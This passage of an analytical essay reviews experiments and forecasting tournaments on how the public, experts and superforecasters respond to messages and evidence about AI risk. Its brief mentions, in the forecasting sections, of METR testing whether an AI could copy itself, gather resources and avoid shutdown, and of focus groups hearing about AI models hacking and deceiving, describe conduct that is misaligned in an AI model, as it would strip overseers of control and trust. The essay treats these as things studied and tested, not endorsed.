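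The lesson could encourage the opposite error of assuming that exponential growth will continue. Epidemics run out of people to infect, and an exponential trend in AI could slow down if developers run short of chips, electricity or money. The questions in these experiments had correct answers because the researchers knew, or had decided, that the growth would continue, whereas much of the expert disagreement about AI is over whether it will.

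## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers and campaigners have also run experiments in which people read or watch something about AI itself. These experiments are fewer and often less rigorous than those on financial advisers or climate forecasts, and several of the people who ran them want the public to worry more about AI.

### Estimates before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, ran some of the earliest tests. Alexia Georgiadis reported ten surveys of 50 people each in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears.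 The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

Georgiadis also asked participants which events could cause human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, an average of 40% ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. Some increase was to be expected, because participants had just spent several minutes on the subject. They could also guess what the researchers hoped to see, and some may have answered accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*.

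Demand effects are especially worrying when researchers ask people directly whether a text has changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave people educational material about AI catastrophe, on which they spent an average of three minutes. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, but some may have said so only to be polite.

The usual remedy is a control group that answers the same questions without seeing the message. Georgiadis had no such group, and neither did Kestin and Soares in their survey of Soares's Harvard audience. Demand effects may be small, though. In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found that telling some participants in survey experiments what the researchers expected to find made almost no difference to the results. But their experiments compared separate groups, and someone who answers the same question just before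 and just after a warning can easily tell that the researcher is looking for a change in that answer.

Georgiadis did not check how long the change lasted, though she cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Nobody appears to have followed up with participants in the other experiments below either. These experiments mostly measure what people think within minutes of reading something, when any message's effect should look strongest.

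A more recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), used longer texts. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that it "thinks", changes readers' opinions. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

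These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for AI's effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. Bayes factors don't measure how large the changes were.

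The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed participants' views about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to catastrophe. Hou and colleagues used different statements on that topic before and after the reading, which would make a real change harder to detect. They also used different statements about safety testing, always in the same order, so the later ones may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of the reading. The result for AI's effect on society is firmer because participants answered the same question both times.

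### Arguments with and without counterarguments

A warning can also backfire. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The polls measured belief, not what people would support or do.

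In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments listed under it. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 80. Many of those who lowered their estimates also said they found the argument fairly compelling.

AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the drop, because estimates rose overall in two later polls without them. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. The average rise was tiny, about 1.3 percentage points. A group of 50 would show the same rise if one person went from 10% to 75% and nobody else changed their estimate.

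The polls with and without counterarguments also surveyed different people at different times, so the results suggest but don't prove that the counterarguments caused the reversal. One reader of the results called it embarrassing for humanity that counterarguments could have such an effect, and proposed following each counterargument with a reply.

A more charitable explanation may be that participants had already allowed for this danger in their first estimate, since most people have seen a film in which machines turn on their makers. They would then have learned little from the argument for danger, while the objections may have been new to them. The counterarguments also came last, so they would have been freshest in people's minds. An experiment that put the counterarguments first for half of the participants could help separate these explanations.

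AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. Its introduction, shared with the other arguments, told participants they would read an argument that advanced AI "might threaten humanity", but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It was third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments.

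People may have found it a compelling argument about music. Even so, the result suggests that asking people how compelling they find a message is a poor way to learn whether it changes their beliefs. Campaigners who rely on focus groups to pick the most persuasive message may be choosing badly.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species came next. But only about 45 people saw each argument in the main poll, so a repeat could easily produce a different order.

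### An expert estimate can lower the public's

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although it is probably the one advocates use most in public. In AI Impacts' version, experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Many people lowered their estimates after reading it.

This is probably because participants had started with higher estimates. Across the polls, the median first estimate was 11% and the average was 24%, so 5% was good news for most of them. Someone who starts at 1% might react the opposite way.

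This may be an example of *anchoring*, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In a classic experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before participants estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen the 10 and 45% for those who had seen the 65. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, but experts know something about AI, so a person who thought the risk was 24% has a good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%. The poll doesn't show whether people were anchored or were sensibly deferring to experts.

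Another reader suspected that many people state a higher probability than they believe. This reader argued that the world would look quite different if the typical person truly expected a one in nine chance of extinction. On this view, the experts' 5% lets people give a number closer to what they already believed.

Whichever explanation is right, advocates who quote the 5% figure may reassure the people they hope to alarm. Quoting the 2023 survey's mean of about 16% instead of its median might have the opposite effect on someone whose initial estimate was 11%, but nobody appears to have tested this.

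People can lower their estimate of the risk without becoming less concerned about it. Someone who learns that experts take a 5% chance of extinction seriously might lower their estimate from 20% to 10% and still decide that governments should treat the problem as urgent. AI Impacts did not ask about priorities, so its polls would not have detected this.

### Percentages, buttons and odds

Participants in AI Impacts' polls answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates even before reading any argument. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of what looks like persuasion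 in such experiments is imprecise use of the slider.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey. It asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" and gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was then 1 in 30 million.

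The second answer is 600,000 times lower than the first. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* points out that the gap was even wider for extinction from any cause, at 750,000 times. Neither number looks like a considered view. A person who says 2% may just be picking a low whole number, and a person who says 1 in 30 million is claiming that AI is less likely to destroy humanity than a given baby is to become president.

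The follow-up both used odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, so it is unclear which change mattered. Odds may invite smaller numbers because people mostly see them used for unlikely events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. Or the examples may have acted as anchors. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing these explanations separately by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with only common examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

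An institute researcher who replied to the critical essay regarded this as a problem of measuring low probabilities rather than the usual effect of wording on opinions. The size of the gap seems to support this view, since a new answer box can hardly have reduced people's fear of AI 600,000-fold. More plausibly, people have a vague sense that extinction is possible but unlikely, and translate it into whatever numbers the question offers. Another staff member expected experts and experienced forecasters to be less affected, since experts mostly have settled views and good forecasters are used to probabilities.

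In the experiments with messages, the direction of a change is therefore more informative than its size. If two random groups answer in the same format and the one that read a warning gives higher numbers, the warning probably had an effect. But the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% that Georgiadis found does not show that the public's real estimate is near 20%, and the same change of mind might have produced a much smaller number in a different format.

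Answers to policy questions also vary with framing, though much less. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across differently framed questions. Part of that range may reflect differences between the policies, since the lowest figure was for national-security testing of only the most capable models.

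### Near and distant dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts with nearer dates worry people more. Their experiment, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), involved 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing, and each group saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast.

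Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated how worried they were about job loss and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Forecasts with shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, concern about unemployment was modestly higher than in the control group, but support for the policies was not.

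UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only participants who read the 2060 forecast were significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That would fit the earlier findings on overconfident advisers, since a forecast of mass automation within two years is bold. But the result only weakly supports this explanation, because two groups may be nearly identical even if one differs significantly from the control group and the other falls just short. The researchers also did not test how credible participants found the forecasts.

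All three forecasts gave a single year, so the experiment varied how soon the event would come but not the forecast's precision or expressed confidence. Job loss is also milder and more familiar than extinction, and people may respond differently to a predicted date for extinction. Still, Menon and Zhang's null result agrees with earlier research in which making a risk feel closer did not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

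Nicolas Bottan and Marcel Preuss of Cornell University registered a related trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in June 2026. They planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. They also planned to record whether participants took up an offer connected with learning new skills, which is closer to action than a stated opinion. The registry lists no results. Because the trial concerns jobs and redistribution, its results would provide little evidence about how people respond to claims of catastrophe.

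### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in the largest set of experiments on AI messages, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

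Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one participant in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

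The "capability" measure doesn't clearly show whether people expected an outcome, because the question asked how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* it. A person can think AI is capable of killing everyone and still doubt that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

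The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's judgements of *present* harms, compared with reading no headlines. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers would be negative.

| Judgement of present harms | When first measured | In the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
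| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Only the +0.18, which is in the opposite direction, clearly remained significant after correction. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least not immediately. But participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate both highly. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so existential warnings might still crowd out present harms in news coverage and lawmaking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and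 the public agenda. Hoes was also cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Participants also rated existential risks about as significant as present harms when asked to judge how significant each outcome would be if it happened. This is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would be much worse than misinformation. They may have rated anything serious highly, much as people in the earlier experiment named similar sums for saving 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds.

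### Which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners also want to know which message would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

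Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The researchers conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

Their method can't support that conclusion, because forced choices show only how messages compare. The themes would still be ranked from first to last whether all 18 messages or none of them would persuade a person to sign a petition. Nobody in the experiment had the chance to sign anything, and AI Impacts' dummy argument about music gives reason not to trust people's judgements of what is compelling. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's ranking. The researchers say this happened to mental health, because of a message about an AI therapist making somebody doubt what was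 real.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and his co-authors include staff of a campaign agency and a think tank. They believe that the danger of extinction is real and want public pressure for regulation, so they have reason to look for messages that work and no obvious reason to make messages about extinction look ineffective. But they also use the paper to argue for a campaign strategy, and they tend to interpret the results in the way that best suits it.

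Better evidence for the ranking comes from a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction motivated people least, scoring 14 out of 100. Two different methods in two countries therefore put extinction last, so other themes are fairly likely to make people more willing to act.

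It is less clear why messages about extinction do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues blame three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Their experiment did not test any of these explanations, and the claim about death is doubtful. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 21 laboratories had tried to reproduce a well-known effect of reminding people of death and had found little sign of it. Participants in the studies by Georgiadis and by Hoes and Gilardi also took in warnings about extinction well enough to change their answers.

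A simpler explanation is that few people know what they could do about extinction. A parent worried about chatbots can take a phone away or write to a school, but someone who has just heard that superhuman AI might kill everyone has no equally obvious next step. People could then believe the warning and still rate it as a poor reason to act.

Campaigners could also combine the themes. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026, using dials to record their reactions to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to recent cases of AI models hacking and deceiving, and ending with catastrophe. That order is plausible, but focus groups are too small to show that it works better than the reverse.

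### Fear, hope and credibility

For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophe. The articles differed in emotional tone. One focused only on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But people found it less credible than the hopeful article, which seems to have limited its effect.

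All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which may explain why it did at least as well as the fearful one. The fearful and hopeful articles also slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk or talk about it.

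Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so any single comparison could be a fluke. There was also only one article for each tone, so, as one reader pointed out, something else about the articles might have caused the differences. For example, the hopeful article conveyed information about possible solutions as well as a mood. Still, the experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that people dismiss whatever they would hate to be true, because participants disliked the fearful article's message and trusted it less, yet it changed their views the most.

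### The missing experiment on confidence

No published experiment appears to have varied how sure a speaker sounds about AI catastrophe while keeping the rest of the message the same. Johanna's articles differed in content as well as tone, and Menon and Zhang changed the date. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, which made the case more one-sided but also took away information.

Hou and colleagues came closest in method. For their main experiment, they rewrote the same articles with and without human-like language, gave them to 800 people and analysed the answers of the 718 who passed the reading test. Describing AI systems as behaving and thinking, rather than as exhibiting patterns, made little or no difference to readers' opinions. That hints that wording matters less than substance, but how human AI sounds is a separate matter from how certain the speaker sounds, which had clear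 effects in the adviser experiments.

An experiment testing the four messages proposed earlier would fill this gap. Two are warnings and two are reassurances, with a confident and a hedged version of each. The warnings could put the risk at 10% and the reassurances at 0.1%.

Researchers would have to measure how far participants' estimates move towards the speaker's number, as in the weight-guessing experiments, rather than whether they rise. AI Impacts' result with the experts' 5% suggests that many participants would start above 10%, so a persuasive warning would lower their estimates. Researchers would also have to ask separately how sure participants are of their new estimates and what they think governments should do.

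The experiment would also have to be large. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, reading five alarming headlines instead of none moved people's answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Suppose that sounding certain increases that effect by half, and that answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as is typical for such a scale. Detecting the increase four times out of five would take about 1,500 people for each version of the article, or 6,000 for all four. Of the experiments on AI messages described here, only Hoes and Gilardi's had that many participants.

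## Forecasting tournaments and how informed forecasters respond to one another

Most participants in the experiments with AI messages knew little about the subject and spent only minutes on it. Participants in forecasting tournaments, by contrast, have weeks or months to think, they read each other's reasons, and the organisers often pay them for accuracy. If they came to agree about the risk from AI, the public could reasonably adopt their estimate, but so far they have not agreed.

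In an ordinary forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events in the near future, and the organisers later score them, for example with the Brier score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls people with an outstanding record in these tournaments *superforecasters*. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this method suits existential risk badly, partly because good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

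One workaround is *reciprocal scoring*. Participants give their own forecasts and predict what the others will say, and the organisers reward those who predict the others best. The hope is that careful people will converge on the truth, so that working out the truth is the best way to predict them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the method did as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it can't expose a mistake that all the participants share.

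### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. The table shows the probability that participants gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction.

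| Group | A quarter answered below | Median | A quarter answered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert's estimate was about eight times the median superforecaster's, but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

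Some of the reasons may be mundane. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that many participants were new to arguments about AI extinction and had to learn them while working on a dozen other questions. One participant doubted that written comment threads were enough and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalled that many of the others suspected the latest progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

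About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' knowledge of AI and the superforecasters' skill at forecasting therefore explain only part of the gap between the groups.

Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain some, but not most, of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough, because the new question covered extinction from any cause and only about two dozen AI experts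 answered it.

The two groups were much closer on what to do. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. A reader who saw only the 0.38% figure might wrongly conclude that superforecasters thought AI risk could be ignored.

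### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single topic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

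Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events contributed a lot to even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

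Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates, and mostly chose ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated how likely each answer was and how it would change their forecasts. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The gap might not narrow even that much, since one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether an AI would have to rent servers and copy itself onto them or break into secure ones, which is much harder.

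At least half of each group had some question whose answer would tell them a fair amount about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a one in five chance of news that would cut it to 6.2%. Without the news, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. But the concerned group mostly chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

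The two groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

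### Freezing or reasonable disagreement

One explanation for this stubbornness is that participants had frozen on their earlier views, as the theory of the need for closure predicts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) favour a related explanation of the 2022 tournament, suggesting that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and more freely when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. The same people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

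The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts is weak evidence, because these people's theory of the danger also implies it. Someone who thinks AI will become deadly once it is much more capable than humans should expect the next few years to be fairly normal and the later part of the century to be terrible. Misjudging other people's opinions is a clearer error, although it could come from spending a lot of time with like-minded people.

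The rival explanation is that the two sides reasoned properly from different starting points. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster puts it at 25%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by ten. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, and the concerned forecaster's rise from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Both have responded equally well to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

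Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting points of this kind. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned group began from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent. Neither group's attitude is silly, and no fact about AI in 2023 could have settled which was better.

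Even so, well-informed people should treat each other's opinions as evidence. Robert Aumann's theorem shows that perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs, who know each other's probabilities and know each other to be rational, cannot disagree. Real people rarely have the same prior beliefs, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, so the theorem doesn't show that the forecasters were irrational. But it raises the question of why a sceptic whose forecast was 0.12% gave so little weight to eleven thoughtful people whose median forecast was 20%. Averaging the two numbers would give about 10%. Staying near 0.12% makes sense only for someone who thinks their own side's judgement on this question is far better than the other side's.

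Reasonable disagreement seems to explain more of the follow-up than freezing does. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, and the sceptics worked far longer than people who just wanted to settle the question would have. They also said in advance which evidence would change their minds, which allows a test in 2030. If the evidence arrives and they don't change their views as they said they would, freezing will seem a much more likely explanation.

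Neither project measured participants' need for closure, and the second had only 22 participants. The participants' reluctance to change their minds is not especially unusual. In *adversarial collaborations*, scientists who disagree design research together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in these collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

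### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a sample of the public. One set of questions was about METR's *time horizon*, the length of the longest software tasks that an AI completes with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The table gives the median forecasts from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

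| Group | Year AI reaches eight-hour tasks | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The longer-term forecasts also look slow, because even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from then on, it would pass eight hours in early 2027, before any of the three median dates.

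Superforecasters on the panel also changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in this survey, panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Four months of argument in 2022 had hardly moved superforecasters, but they moved the most of the three groups after nine months of watching AI improve. This fits the follow-up, in which sceptics said they wanted demonstrations.

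People can expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting it to be harmful. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, which also expected the slowest progress.

Some of the panel's questions are also easy to misreport, because their outcomes depend on what panelists will later think. In an earlier survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, but the institute restored the original wording after a reader objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two claims differ because every panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being sure that the scenario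 itself would not happen.

### Famous pundits and fast progress

The classic evidence against trusting confident experts comes from Tetlock's earlier research. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He then collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident and worse at forecasting than their obscure colleagues.

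Tetlock attributed this partly to style of thinking. "Hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many ideas and often change their minds. But hedgehogs give better interviews. Journalists may seek out bold forecasters, or fame may make people bolder, and the correlation doesn't show which. Either way, an audience that chooses forecasters by their confidence or prominence will probably get worse forecasts.

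Recent forecasts of AI progress do not fit this lesson well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies, who are among the most prominent and commercially interested forecasters, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

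Some forecasts were far off. Todd, who is on the expert panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, by Todd's account, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even AI 2027, which many critics accused of hype, underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company, though events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario.

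Scoring forecasts before their deadline does make them look too low. If AI has already passed a forecast for the end of 2026 by October, the forecast counts as a miss, but one that AI hasn't reached yet can still come true. The misses also share a cause, because most people were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and it did. That makes them closer to one big surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Neither point explains the difference between 32% and 94%. However, forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now were right.

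Listeners could learn little from the speakers' prominence in this case. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Both men are famous and sounded sure, so listeners would have done better to look at the trend in test scores.

### From AI progress to extinction

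Superforecasters gave low estimates of both AI progress and AI risk, and their estimates of progress have proved too low. This could suggest that they are also wrong about extinction. The 2022 tournament provides a way to check this inference, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers.

Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI, while experts had given them 24.6%. Three of the questions were about test scores, and the fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters were on average no more accurate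 than a simple rule that extended the current trend. More accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

Faster progress probably changes the sceptics' estimates so little because they already expect powerful AI this century. In the follow-up, they put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%. If all of the risk comes from powerful AI, the chance of catastrophe given its arrival is 0.12% / 0.9, or about 0.13%. Certainty that it will arrive by 2100 would therefore raise their estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so the disagreement is almost entirely about what powerful AI would do.

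Early arrival could still matter, because it leaves less time to prepare and more years in which something could go wrong before 2100. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. Todd's results therefore give sceptics who were counting on slow progress good reason to raise their estimates somewhat. They also weaken the argument that the public should trust a low estimate because superforecasters have the best record, since that record comes mainly from politics and economics. However, they do not show that 20% is closer to the truth than 0.12%.

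### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

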